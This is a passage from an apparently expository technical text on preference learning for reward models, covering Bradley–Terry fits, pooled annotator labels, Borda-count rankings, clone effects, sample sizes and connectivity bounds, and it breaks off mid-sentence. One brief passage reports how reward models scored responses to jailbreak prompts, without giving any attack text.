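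With the relative present, those odds were about 10% higher (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16). The relative took votes mainly from its sibling, as the blue bus takes passengers from the red one. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, which is the comparison that matters for a reward model, the average shift fell to 0.03 and its interval included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect of 0.12.

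The evidence from people is thinner. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown together, Bakshi and colleagues found a clear shift for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. So independence probably fails for near-copies, but the failure looks modest when the prompt is held constant.

### Judging an agent's behaviour

Researchers usually assume that annotators comparing clips of a robot or a simulated car score each clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret instead, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available.

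Suppose an agent loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal. In the first clip, the agent starts next to the goal and takes two steps away from it. In the second, it starts far off and takes two steps towards it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so an annotator who judged by partial return would be indifferent. The second agent has zero regret because it made no mistakes, while the first has a regret of four points because it wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With this difference, the logistic formula gives a probability of 0.982 for preferring the second clip.

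Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described human preferences better than the partial-return model and led to better-performing reward functions. They also proved that, with unlimited data from an annotator who judges by regret, the regret model identifies the best ways for the agent to act. The partial-return model has no such guarantee, even when the annotator judges by partial return.

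Both models use the same logistic formula, so this result is not evidence against additivity. But if people judge by regret, a high score means the agent acted well in its situation, and the p* calculated from such scores would not favour the clips with the best outcomes.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that annotators also consider the agent's abilities. For example, a fast route along a cliff edge that is a good choice for an expert driver is a bad one for a clumsy driver. In their model, annotators judge each action by what they believe the agent will do afterwards, rather than by assuming it will drive perfectly.

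They tested this with a simulated self-driving car. One group of participants first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All then compared the same 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Participants who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, with most of the rest excluded for failing attention and quality checks, and it used only answers given with extreme confidence.

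If the finding holds, a short video can change the comparison probabilities for the same clips. Each group might still follow the ratio rule, but with a different p*. A reward model would then recover the preferences of annotators who hold a particular belief about the agent, and those preferences could become outdated as training improves the agent.

### How many judgments a test needs

Formal tests on large datasets usually reject the Bradley–Terry model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that likelihood-ratio tests reject it on all eight real-world datasets tested, one of them from a chatbot arena. The tests check whether adding a predictor improves the model's forecasts, which it could not do if the model were correct. However, they assume that strengths stay constant, so a player who improves over the years could cause a rejection even if the choice rule holds.

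Xing's test on Arena votes, which found weak cycles, also rejected the model when it used the likelihood ratio (p = 0.007). The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). The estimated excess of cycles was largest for coding prompts. With this many votes, the test can detect even small departures from the model, so we can't conclude much from a rejection about how much harm the model does.

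Small datasets have the opposite problem. Separating Gumbel from Gaussian noise in the worked example takes thousands of judgments because the predictions for A over C, 0.857 and 0.865, differ by only 0.0083. The standard error of a proportion near 0.857 is 0.35 / √n, where n is the number of independent judgments. For the difference to equal two standard errors,

n = (2 × 0.35 / 0.0083)² ≈ 7,000.

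This assumes the other two probabilities are known exactly. If the experimenter must estimate all three, the requirement rises to about 15,000 judgments of each pair. Even then, the test would detect the difference only about half the time.

Large violations are much easier to find. If the annotator actually preferred A to C 75% of the time, about 40 judgments would be enough to reach two standard errors. Tests can therefore rule out large violations of additivity with few judgments, but the exact shape of the noise may stay unknown for any realistic annotator.

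One way around the problem is to estimate the curve's shape instead of choosing it in advance. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) replaces the logistic function with a flexible curve that never decreases and is learned together with the scores. This improved predictions for football, baseball and tennis. The same approach could work on preference data, but the scores would no longer correspond to log p* unless the learned curve turned out to be logistic.

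More data does not help test the ratio rule if the compared pairs form no loops. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves a similar limit for its tests on comparisons with numerical outcomes. Independence is even harder to test in general. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) shows that any test able to catch every kind of violation needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of options. A test for one predicted violation, such as the effect of near-copies, can work with a far smaller sample.

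### Evidence for long texts

Most preference data for language models cannot show whether annotators follow the ratio rule. A dataset with a single pair of responses per prompt contains no loops. Rankings of several responses do, but an annotator who ranks nine responses cannot express a cycle, even if separate comparisons would have revealed one.

A better experiment would give annotators several responses to each prompt and ask about every pair separately, in random order and with long gaps between related questions. Some responses would be lightly edited copies of others, because choice research predicts the largest errors for such near-copies. The same annotators would also pick the best from sets of three, with and without a near-copy, to test independence.

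The main obstacle is that the same pair must be judged many times. A discrepancy like the one between the two Llama models, 64.7% instead of 60.3%, takes about 500 judgments of one pair to reach two standard errors. No annotator will read the same two long replies 500 times, and judgments from an annotator who remembers the last verdict would not be independent. Experimenters would have to combine many prompts, with separate scores for each so that averaging does not create false violations of the rule. Near-copies make this feasible because the predicted error always has the same direction.

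Testing the exponent would require a text version of the fish farm. Experimenters could teach annotators to recognize replies from a fictional help desk, controlling how often each length and tone occurs, and then ask which of two new replies came from that desk. If a reward model trained on the answers reproduced the taught frequencies, that would directly support the density view for long texts, at least where annotators are reporting beliefs. Experimenters can't teach people their own preferences in this way. The closest substitute is to test Luce's definition of p* by offering annotators larger sets of replies and checking whether scores fitted to pairs predict how often annotators pick each reply.

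## Whether labels pooled from several annotators describe one distribution

Theorem 1 assumes that every label comes from one annotator with one p*. Preference datasets rarely meet this condition because they usually contain pooled labels, which are comparisons from several people merged without recording who made them. Even if each person follows the ratio rule exactly, a reward model trained on pooled labels can recover a distribution that is neither any one person's nor their average.

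### Two coffee drinkers

Suppose two annotators compare iced, lukewarm and hot coffee. The first likes iced coffee and has p* = 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 for the three drinks in that order. The second likes hot coffee and has the reverse, 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. Each follows the ratio rule and labels half of the comparisons for each pair of drinks.

| Comparison | Iced-coffee drinker | Hot-coffee drinker | Pooled labels | One annotator with the averaged distribution |
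|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm over iced | 0.192 | 0.950 | 0.571 | 0.319 |
| Lukewarm over hot | 0.950 | 0.192 | 0.571 | 0.319 |
| Iced over hot | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column describes a single person whose p* is the average of the two annotators' distributions, with 0.19 for lukewarm coffee and 0.405 for each of the other drinks. That person would usually reject lukewarm coffee, but in the pooled labels it wins most of its comparisons with each alternative. A reward model fits the pooled column by scoring lukewarm coffee 0.286 and the other two drinks 0. Converting these scores to probabilities gives 0.30 for each of the other drinks and 0.40 for lukewarm coffee, although both annotators give lukewarm coffee 0.19.

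The two kinds of average differ because they weight the annotators differently. If annotator i supplies a share wᵢ of the labels, the pooled comparison probability is

sum over i of wᵢ · Pᵢ(A ≻ B).

Applying the ratio rule to the averaged distribution gives

[ sum over i of wᵢ · pᵢ(A) ] / [ sum over i of wᵢ · (pᵢ(A) + pᵢ(B)) ].

This is also an average of the individual comparison probabilities, but with weights proportional to wᵢ · (pᵢ(A) + pᵢ(B)), so an annotator has more influence on a pair they like more. For lukewarm against iced, the iced-coffee drinker gives the two drinks a total probability of 0.99 and the hot-coffee drinker gives them 0.20, so the weights are 83% and 17%. Pooling instead weights the two people equally, so the hot-coffee drinker's strong preference for lukewarm over iced counts as much as the other person's preference, even though the hot-coffee drinker would seldom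 order either drink.

The pooled probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, since the log-odds around the loop add to zero. No test of fit on the pairs could distinguish these two people from one person with p* = 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The exact fit depends on the symmetry of the example. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry annotators does not, in general, follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the iced-coffee drinker supplied 60% of the labels, adding the log-odds of the other two pairs would give a probability of 0.593 that lukewarm beats hot, but the true probability would be 0.647. If the other two probabilities were known, about 300 judgments of that pair would reveal the difference at two standard errors.

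The problem would appear even in the symmetric case if the two annotators chose among all three drinks. They would pick lukewarm coffee 19% of the time, but the fitted distribution predicts 40%.

### Simulated annotators

The coffee scenario comes from Dumoulin and colleagues, who simulated it on a temperature scale from −10 to 10. They reused the two-humped distribution from their first demonstration, but had each hump represent a different annotator's preferences. One annotator, who supplied two fifths of the labels, liked iced coffee, at around −2.5, and the other liked hot coffee, at around 2.5. A model trained on the pooled labels under the ratio rule missed both humps and, in their words, learned to serve lukewarm coffee to both annotators.

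A single annotator whose preference distribution had both humps would choose a temperature of 0 over −2.5 less than 2% of the time. In the pooled labels, 0 beats −2.5 in 60% of comparisons, because the hot-coffee drinker almost always prefers the warmer of the two. A temperature of 0 also beats 2.5 in 42% of comparisons.

A second experiment again used the language models trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. It paired the annotator modelled on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens with another modelled on sentences of up to 20. For each of 32,768 pairs written by the model trained on all lengths, the experimenters picked one annotator at random as the judge. Both annotators and the trained model used the length-normalised rule, so the only mismatch was the number of annotators. After training, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When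 the labels instead came from one annotator whose p* was the average of the two distributions, the model correctly learned to write both short and long sentences.

Unlike lukewarm coffee, medium-length sentences were probably not the pooled favourite. Averaging the two annotators' mean comparison probabilities gives 0.60 for short over medium, 0.57 for medium over long and 0.53 for short over long. The annotators' strong preferences nearly cancel, so training does little to move the model away from the medium-length sentences it could already write.

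### Ranking by average win rate

When all pairs are equally frequent, Bradley–Terry scores rank outputs by their Borda count, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this also holds for pooled labels. Their result covers any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the labelling instructions or the day of the week.

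A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, extends the theorem to any sampling distribution D with a short proof, as long as both outputs in a pair are independent draws from it. Define

Borda(A) = average over B from D of P(A ≻ B).

At the minimum of the loss, the fit preserves each output's share of wins, so

Borda(A) = average over B from D of σ(r(A) − r(B)).

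Let F(t) be the average of σ(t − r(B)) over B drawn from D. F is the same function for every output, and it rises with t because each term does. Since Borda(A) = F(r(A)), one output has a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof requires that the model can give each output its own score and that the loss has a finite minimum.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on a toy problem where each output was a number a between 0 and 1. An output's utility was a if it was below 0.8, and otherwise either 2a or zero with equal probability. Expected utility therefore rises steadily with a, but the Borda count falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold, because the riskier outputs lose half the time to nearly every other output. The learned scores followed the Borda count.

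An example from their proofs shows what the ranking leaves out. Three groups of annotators assign these utilities to three responses and always choose the response they value more from each pair.

| Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The average utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. The votes follow nearly the same pattern as in Xing's example. A gets 60% of the votes against B and against C, but B gets 90% against C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, because B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 60%.

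Annotators who understood this could exploit it by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda voting. If the largest group pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 30% of its comparisons with C, and A would come first.

### The choice of alternatives

The choice of pairs can change the target reward for pooled labels, as it can for cyclic preferences, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the draws and the other two are equally frequent, the fitted model ranks the second response above the first. Raising the third response's share to 4% reverses that order.

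They also looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They treated the answer options as the outputs and estimated each political group's rewards from how often its members chose each option. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top-ranked option on 136 of them. The reward estimates rely on an assumed choice rule, and nobody compared the options in pairs, but the result still suggests that the problem extends beyond invented numbers.

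Near-copies have a similar effect. In the example with three groups, suppose the developer adds two light rewordings of B, and annotators split evenly between versions. Half of B's comparisons are now with its own copies, and it wins 50% of those, so its average win rate drops from 0.65 to 0.575. A's stays at 0.60, so A now ranks first even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward training is not robust to such approximate clones. They demonstrate the effect with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions about romance highest when trained on the original data, but scored those about art highest after approximate clones were added.

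Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A near-copy then shares the original's weight and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. In the Paris test, the weighted method kept the average scores for the three topics roughly stable. The guarantee depends on a measure of distance between texts, and on annotators giving similar rewards to texts that are close by that measure. The researchers add that their test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

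### The case for a compromise

Some people defend the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable responses, so that a response to which no group strongly objects can beat one that a narrow majority prefers. In the example above, 40% of annotators rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. The classic criticism is that the Borda count favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

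Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for a varied population should maximise the members' average reward. If each coffee drinker's reward is log p*, averaging the rewards and converting the result to a distribution gives 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24, which puts even more weight on lukewarm coffee than the pooled fit does. So although the pooled reward model is wrong about how often people want lukewarm coffee, it may well be the right choice for a café that must serve everyone the same drink.

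Extreme options can also have the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues imagine summaries that are short, medium or long. One third of annotators assign them rewards of 0, 1 and 4, in that order, another third 4, 1 and 0, and the rest 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of the pooled comparisons against each of the other two, so the reward model narrowly ranks them first.

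Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled ranking matches average utility. Each annotator's utility for an output must equal the average plus a personal deviation. These deviations must be independent, follow the same distribution for every output, and be able to change the result of a close comparison. The condition therefore requires people to disagree to the same degree about every output. The coffee drinkers don't meet it, because they agree about lukewarm coffee and disagree sharply about the other two.

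Without that condition, anonymous comparisons may not show which response is better on average. Suppose everyone assigns A a utility of 0. If half the annotators assign B a utility of 3 and half assign it −1, B is better on average. If the values are instead 1 and −3, B is worse on average. In both cases each response wins half the comparisons, so no training method could tell the two cases apart. Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for two annotators who make noisy Bradley–Terry choices.

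Halpern and colleagues also bound how far the Borda winner's average reward can fall below the best achievable. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and annotators prefer A to B with probability σ(η(r(A) − r(B))), so a larger η means more consistent choices. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average reward to the Borda winner's grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². For large η, no method that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio much lower than η/2. The guarantee weakens as annotators become more consistent because their choices then reveal less about how much each person cares.

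The Borda count does meet one minimal guarantee, that A scores higher than B if every annotator prefers A. Halpern and colleagues point out that even this can fail when the model cannot score each response freely, for example when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features. Training then finds the best overall fit across all pairs, which can rank some pairs against the annotators' unanimous preference.

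### Labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Pooling can also merge different standards of judgment. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset contains some comparisons in which annotators picked the more helpful response and others in which they picked the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to train reward models based on Llama-2-7B.

At first the models could predict the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The experimenters therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the models on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response.

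| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two, as expected of a compromise. The experiment does not test the Borda theorem directly, because nobody measured the comparison probabilities. It also required relabelling to hide the standard, so pooling may do less damage when the prompt reveals which standard applied.

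As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. One version gives a mean and a variance, and the other gives probabilities for ten possible scores. In the first version, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores after training on pooled labels, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. The method thus detected the mixture without any information about it. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions, instead of by the average, reduced the rate at which the second version favored harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

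These models treat the scores of two responses as independent draws. They can represent disagreement about iced coffee and about hot coffee, but not that the people who like one dislike the other. They therefore do not recover any annotator's p*.

### Recording who made each label

The most direct remedy is to keep track of which annotator gave each label. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving the reward model an annotator ID as an extra input or, where opinions are polarised along known lines, details such as age and location. If an annotator follows the ratio rule and labels enough pairs, Theorem 1 then applies to that person separately. But an annotator's ID provides no information about a new user, and a typical annotator sees only a small fraction of the prompts.

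Even knowing just that two labels came from the same person can help show whether annotators share one distribution. Suppose each coffee drinker compares lukewarm with iced and then lukewarm with hot. If everyone had the fitted distribution, lukewarm would win both comparisons with probability 0.571 × 0.571 = 0.326. For either of the actual annotators, the probability is 0.192 × 0.950 = 0.182. About 30 people, each labelling both pairs, would be enough to separate these probabilities by two standard errors. Unlinked comparisons could not distinguish the two cases, however many were collected. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of annotator types.

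Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO. When annotators differ, the pooled comparison probability is approximately

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where m is the average difference in reward between the two responses, V is the variance of that difference across annotators, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard DPO ignores the second term. Linked labels make it possible to estimate V, which they prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot do from anonymous data. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of annotator, the correction moved the tuned model closer to the one that maximises average reward.

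If every type of annotator labels every pair, a method can recover the average reward exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. The two coffee drinkers both prefer lukewarm to iced with probability 0.182 and both prefer iced with probability 0.040, so when they agree, the odds favor lukewarm by 4.5 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is the sum of the two annotators' reward differences, and half of that sum is the average. The method discards the other 78% of the labels on this pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss that trains the language model directly in this way can use the disagreements and still converge on the right answer. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores uses all the labels, but it takes more computing and storage.

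### Separating annotators without identities

A mixture model is meant to separate the annotators using only the pooled labels. It assumes that the comparison probabilities are a weighted average of several Bradley–Terry models and fits them jointly. Dumoulin and colleagues tested this on their simulated coffee drinkers. They added a little random noise to two copies of the pretrained model so that the copies could diverge, then trained them on the pooled labels. The two copies recovered the two annotators' distributions, and their weighted average matched the correct overall distribution.

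The same approach failed in the experiment with short and long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues do not explain the failure, but they note that the method requires knowing the number of groups in advance. They call discovering annotator groups without IDs a difficult and open problem.

Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to separate the annotators. With n outputs, two Bradley–Terry annotators and an unknown mixing weight give 2(n − 1) + 1 unknowns, while the data provide one probability for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three outputs give three probabilities for five unknowns, four give six for seven, and five give ten for nine. Recovery is therefore impossible with fewer than five outputs, and having more probabilities than unknowns does not guarantee it with five or more.

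According to Fang and colleagues, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) used algebraic geometry to prove that mixtures of two Bradley–Terry models are generically identifiable when there are at least five outputs and the data cover every pair. This means that the mixture can be recovered, up to swapping which annotator is which, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. For example, if the two annotators are identical, the data cannot determine the mixing weight. Many questions about other mixtures remain open.

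This result is compatible with the impossibility proof for average rewards, which needs only two outputs. But the result assumes exact probabilities for every pair among the same five outputs, and a typical preference dataset has one comparison for each prompt. Separating the annotators in such a dataset also requires assuming that each annotator applies the same tastes across prompts.

Asking annotators for more than pairwise choices can help here too. Fang and colleagues report that when annotators rank all n responses, and n is at least six, mixtures of the corresponding ranking model are generically identifiable for up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! groups, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With nine responses, that is six groups. Halpern and colleagues cite a similar result for asking people to pick the best of three, again under structural conditions.

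Halpern and colleagues describe another method, which fits a small collection of reward models whose combined choices match the pooled comparison probabilities, without grouping the annotators first. It preserves disagreement that a single reward would average away. But matching the probabilities does not guarantee that each model corresponds to a real group. In the coffee example, a single model with the distribution 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 matches them exactly.

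Personalised reward models instead infer each user's tastes from a few of that user's own comparisons. Some represent the user with a hidden variable, and others with weights on shared reward components. Shirali and colleagues also cite work that adapts a language model to a person through in-context learning, where examples in the prompt guide the model without changing its parameters. All these methods need several labels known to come from the same person, and they rely on people differing in only a few ways. A user whose tastes fall outside the patterns in the training data would get the reward of the known type that best fits their few answers.

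## How many comparisons recovery takes, and over which pairs

Theorem 1 assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair. In practice, even a single annotator who follows the ratio rule exactly can make only finitely many comparisons, covering a small share of the possible pairs. How close a fitted reward comes to log p* therefore depends on how many comparisons the annotator made and which pairs they covered.

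### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a point for each output and a line between any two outputs the annotator compared. Suppose p* gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the annotator compares only A with B and C with D. With unlimited verdicts we learn that A is twice as probable as B and C is three times as probable as D, but not how the probability divides between the two pairs. A distribution that gives A and B a total of 0.01 fits as well as one that gives them 0.99.

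The graph must therefore be connected, so that a path of compared pairs leads from any output to any other. A connected graph is also sufficient if the annotator follows the ratio rule and gives unlimited verdicts. Connecting 1,000 outputs takes at least 999 different pairs. A developer who draws the pairs at random needs about 5,000 for a 95% chance of connecting all the outputs.

With limited data, an output can happen to win all its comparisons. As with perfectly consistent labels, it then has no finite best score, and its estimated probability of winning is 1. The same happens to any group of outputs that never loses to the rest. To rule this out, every division of the outputs into two groups must leave each group with at least one win against the other. The best-fitting scores are then finite and unique up to an added constant. Zermelo gave this condition in his work on chess, and the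 mathematician Lester Ford rediscovered it in 1957.

In the worked example with three responses, where p* is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one verdict per pair meets this condition only if the verdicts form a cycle, which happens one time in seven. Five verdicts per pair meet it 84% of the time, and ten meet it 98%.

A typical preference dataset has one comparison per prompt, so it fails the condition on every prompt. Reward models still produce finite scores because one network scores every response to every prompt, and because developers stop training early or penalise large weights. The relative probability of two responses that nobody compared depends on how the network generalises, which Theorem 1 does not cover.

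### How many verdicts fix a ratio

If the annotator prefers A to B with probability w, then n independent verdicts give an estimate of the log-odds with a standard error of about 1 / √(n · w(1 − w)). Estimating the ratio p*(A) / p*(B) to within about 10% requires a standard error of 0.1, which takes 400 verdicts if the two outputs are equally probable and about 820 if the ratio is 6 to 1. If the ratio is 100 to 1, it takes about 10,200, because the precision depends mostly on how often the annotator picks the less probable output, which happens only once in 101 comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues used signals of preference strength to reduce the data needed by at most 39% in their simulations, a small saving compared with the 25-fold difference between equal probabilities and a 100 to 1 ratio.

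Comparing through an intermediate output can reduce the number of comparisons needed to measure a large ratio. If A is ten times as probable as M, and M is ten times as probable as Z, then 2,420 comparisons of A with M and 2,420 of M with Z give the same precision as 10,200 direct comparisons of A with Z. The variances of the estimated log ratios add along a chain of comparisons. When separate chains connect the same two outputs, the reciprocals of their variances add to give the reciprocal of the combined variance.

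A graph can also be connected but have too few comparisons between two of its parts. Suppose the annotator from the four-output example makes 10,000 comparisons, with 1% between B and C and the rest split evenly between the original two pairs. The 4,950 comparisons of A and B determine their ratio to within about 6% at two standard errors, but the 100 comparisons of B and C leave their ratio uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The estimated total probability of A and B could therefore be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.69, when the true value is 0.6.

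### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues generalise these ideas to reward models of any form, including neural networks. They call the difference between two responses' scores the margin. A model orders two responses correctly if the error in its estimated margin is smaller than the true margin. Pairs with large margins are therefore easy to order, but their exact ratio takes the most verdicts to measure, so a dataset that is good for ranking can be poor for recovering p*.

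Their second quantity, connectivity, measures how well the training comparisons cover the responses on which the developer will test the model. Take any two score functions f and g that the reward model could represent, and calculate

(average over training pairs of the squared difference between f's margin and g's) / (variance of f − g over test responses).

The connectivity λ is the smallest value this ratio can take. If λ is zero or close to zero, two score functions can agree on nearly everything in the training data and still differ on the test responses, so we cannot use the data to choose between them.

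When every response has its own free score and the test responses are equally frequent, λ is the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix. For four responses, λ is 2.67 if all six pairs are equally frequent. It is 0.04 for the graph with the weak link and zero for the graph in two pieces.

The error bound of Pukdee and colleagues covers a model that can represent the true scores, all of which lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

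average squared error in the margins ≤ (1/λ) · (1/c) · ( complexity + M · √(log(2/δ) / n) ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, and the complexity term measures how easily the model could fit random labels. M is log(1 + e^(2B)), and c is σ(2B) · (1 − σ(2B)), the value of w(1 − w) for the most lopsided pair the score limits allow. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound. Widening the range of scores raises it far more, since c falls from 0.105 when B = 1 to 0.000045 when B = 5.

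A second bound is on how accurately the model orders the test pairs. For any cutoff k, accuracy is at least the share of pairs with a true margin of k or more, minus a term proportional to the first bound divided by k². Accuracy can therefore be high despite large errors if the true margins are also large.

Both results are worst-case guarantees, and they show the direction of an effect better than its size. The part of the first bound that depends explicitly on n shrinks as 1/√n, while classical theory for a fixed set of free scores gives a squared error proportional to 1/n. The networks in the 16-item simulation improved more slowly than either rate. With about a thousand times as many comparisons, their score error fell by only about 60%. The training procedure may have limited them, since every run lasted 200 epochs and the experimenters tuned the learning rate on only 2,048 validation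 comparisons.

In the same simulated setting, Pukdee and colleagues tested each factor separately. To change the margins, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which raised the smallest gap to 0.125. The networks then ordered more pairs correctly, especially with little data and on the pairs that had been closest. But evenly spaced scores define a different distribution, so this change doesn't help someone who wants to know p*.

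To change the connectivity, they kept the scores and varied the rejected responses, drawing each with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is its score. A positive α favours high-scoring responses, and a negative α favours low-scoring ones. Estimated connectivity peaked at 3.97 when α = −0.5 and fell to 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. Accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was very low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

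The low figure at α = 16 matters for developers who alternate between tuning a model and collecting new comparisons, because later rounds increasingly compare good responses with each other. Those comparisons show precisely how the best responses differ among themselves, but less precisely how they differ from the rest, and p* depends on both.

### A test on four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real data. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. Each model was a linear scoring layer on top of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights they left unchanged. They tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback. Of the four datasets, UltraFeedback contains general requests to a chatbot, SHP comes from votes on Reddit comments, and HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety.

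| Training data | Accuracy | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 8.96 | 11.3 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 15.14 | 8.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 0.85 | 10.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 3.30 | 10.8 |

SHP beat the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity with the test data. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins. With two factors and only four datasets, almost any ordering could be explained this way. UltraFeedback also had a simpler advantage, since its training and test data came from the same source. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy was no lower.

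In the version of the connectivity measure used here, λ equals 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. This is probably because λ is a worst case over the thousands of directions in which a linear scoring layer can vary, and 10,000 pairs barely cover some of them.

The experimenters relabelled the test set with the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from a larger reward-modelling effort, so none of the test labels came from people. The accuracies therefore measure agreement with that model's ordering, and do not show whether the margins match log p* for any annotator.

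### Why the winners do not follow p*

Since comparisons give so little direct information about large ratios, one might hope to estimate p* from the winning outputs alone. In the worked example with equally frequent pairs, however, the winners' distribution of 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13 was flatter than p*. If the two outputs in each pair are independent draws from a sampling distribution D, the distribution of winners is

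p_w(x) = 2 · D(x) · Borda(x),

where Borda(x) is the Borda count of x, its average win rate. The factor of 2 appears because each comparison shows two outputs and has one winner.

Even if an output wins all of its comparisons, p_w(x) is at most twice D(x). If three responses appear equally often, none can make up more than two thirds of the winners, even if its probability under p* is 0.99. The distribution of winners is therefore usually more spread out than p*, and it also depends on which outputs the developer chose to show.

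Mikkola and colleagues noted in the earlier of their two papers that raising p_w to some power often gives a good approximation to p*, but no single power is exact in general. In the worked example, matching the ratio of A to B requires a power of 2.03, while matching the ratio of B to C requires 1.08.

### The tempering field

In their later paper, Mikkola and colleagues derive the correction exactly for continuous outputs by letting the power vary from place to place. Let D be uniform, and let w be the probability that x beats an alternative x′:

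w = σ( (log p*(x) − log p*(x′)) / s ),

where s is the noise scale, which the method has to take as known. Since D is uniform, p_w(x) is proportional to the average of w over all alternatives. If log p*(x) rises by a small amount ε, each w rises by ε · w(1 − w) / s. Dividing the average rise by the average of w gives the change in log p_w(x), and so

slope of log p*(x) = τ(x) · slope of log p_w(x),

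τ(x) = s · (average of w) / (average of w(1 − w)).

Mikkola and colleagues call τ the tempering field. In several dimensions, the equation means the two slopes point in the same direction at every x and differ only in length. The slope of log p* at every x determines p*, because the total probability must be 1.

The field τ is largest where p* is high. In those regions x beats almost every alternative, so a further rise in p*(x) hardly changes how often it wins, and the correction has to be strong. For a standard normal distribution on the interval from −5 to 5, with s = 1, τ is 8.9 at the peak and 4.1 four standard deviations away. τ approaches s where nearly every alternative is much more probable than x.

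The algorithm turns this formula into samples from an estimate of p*:

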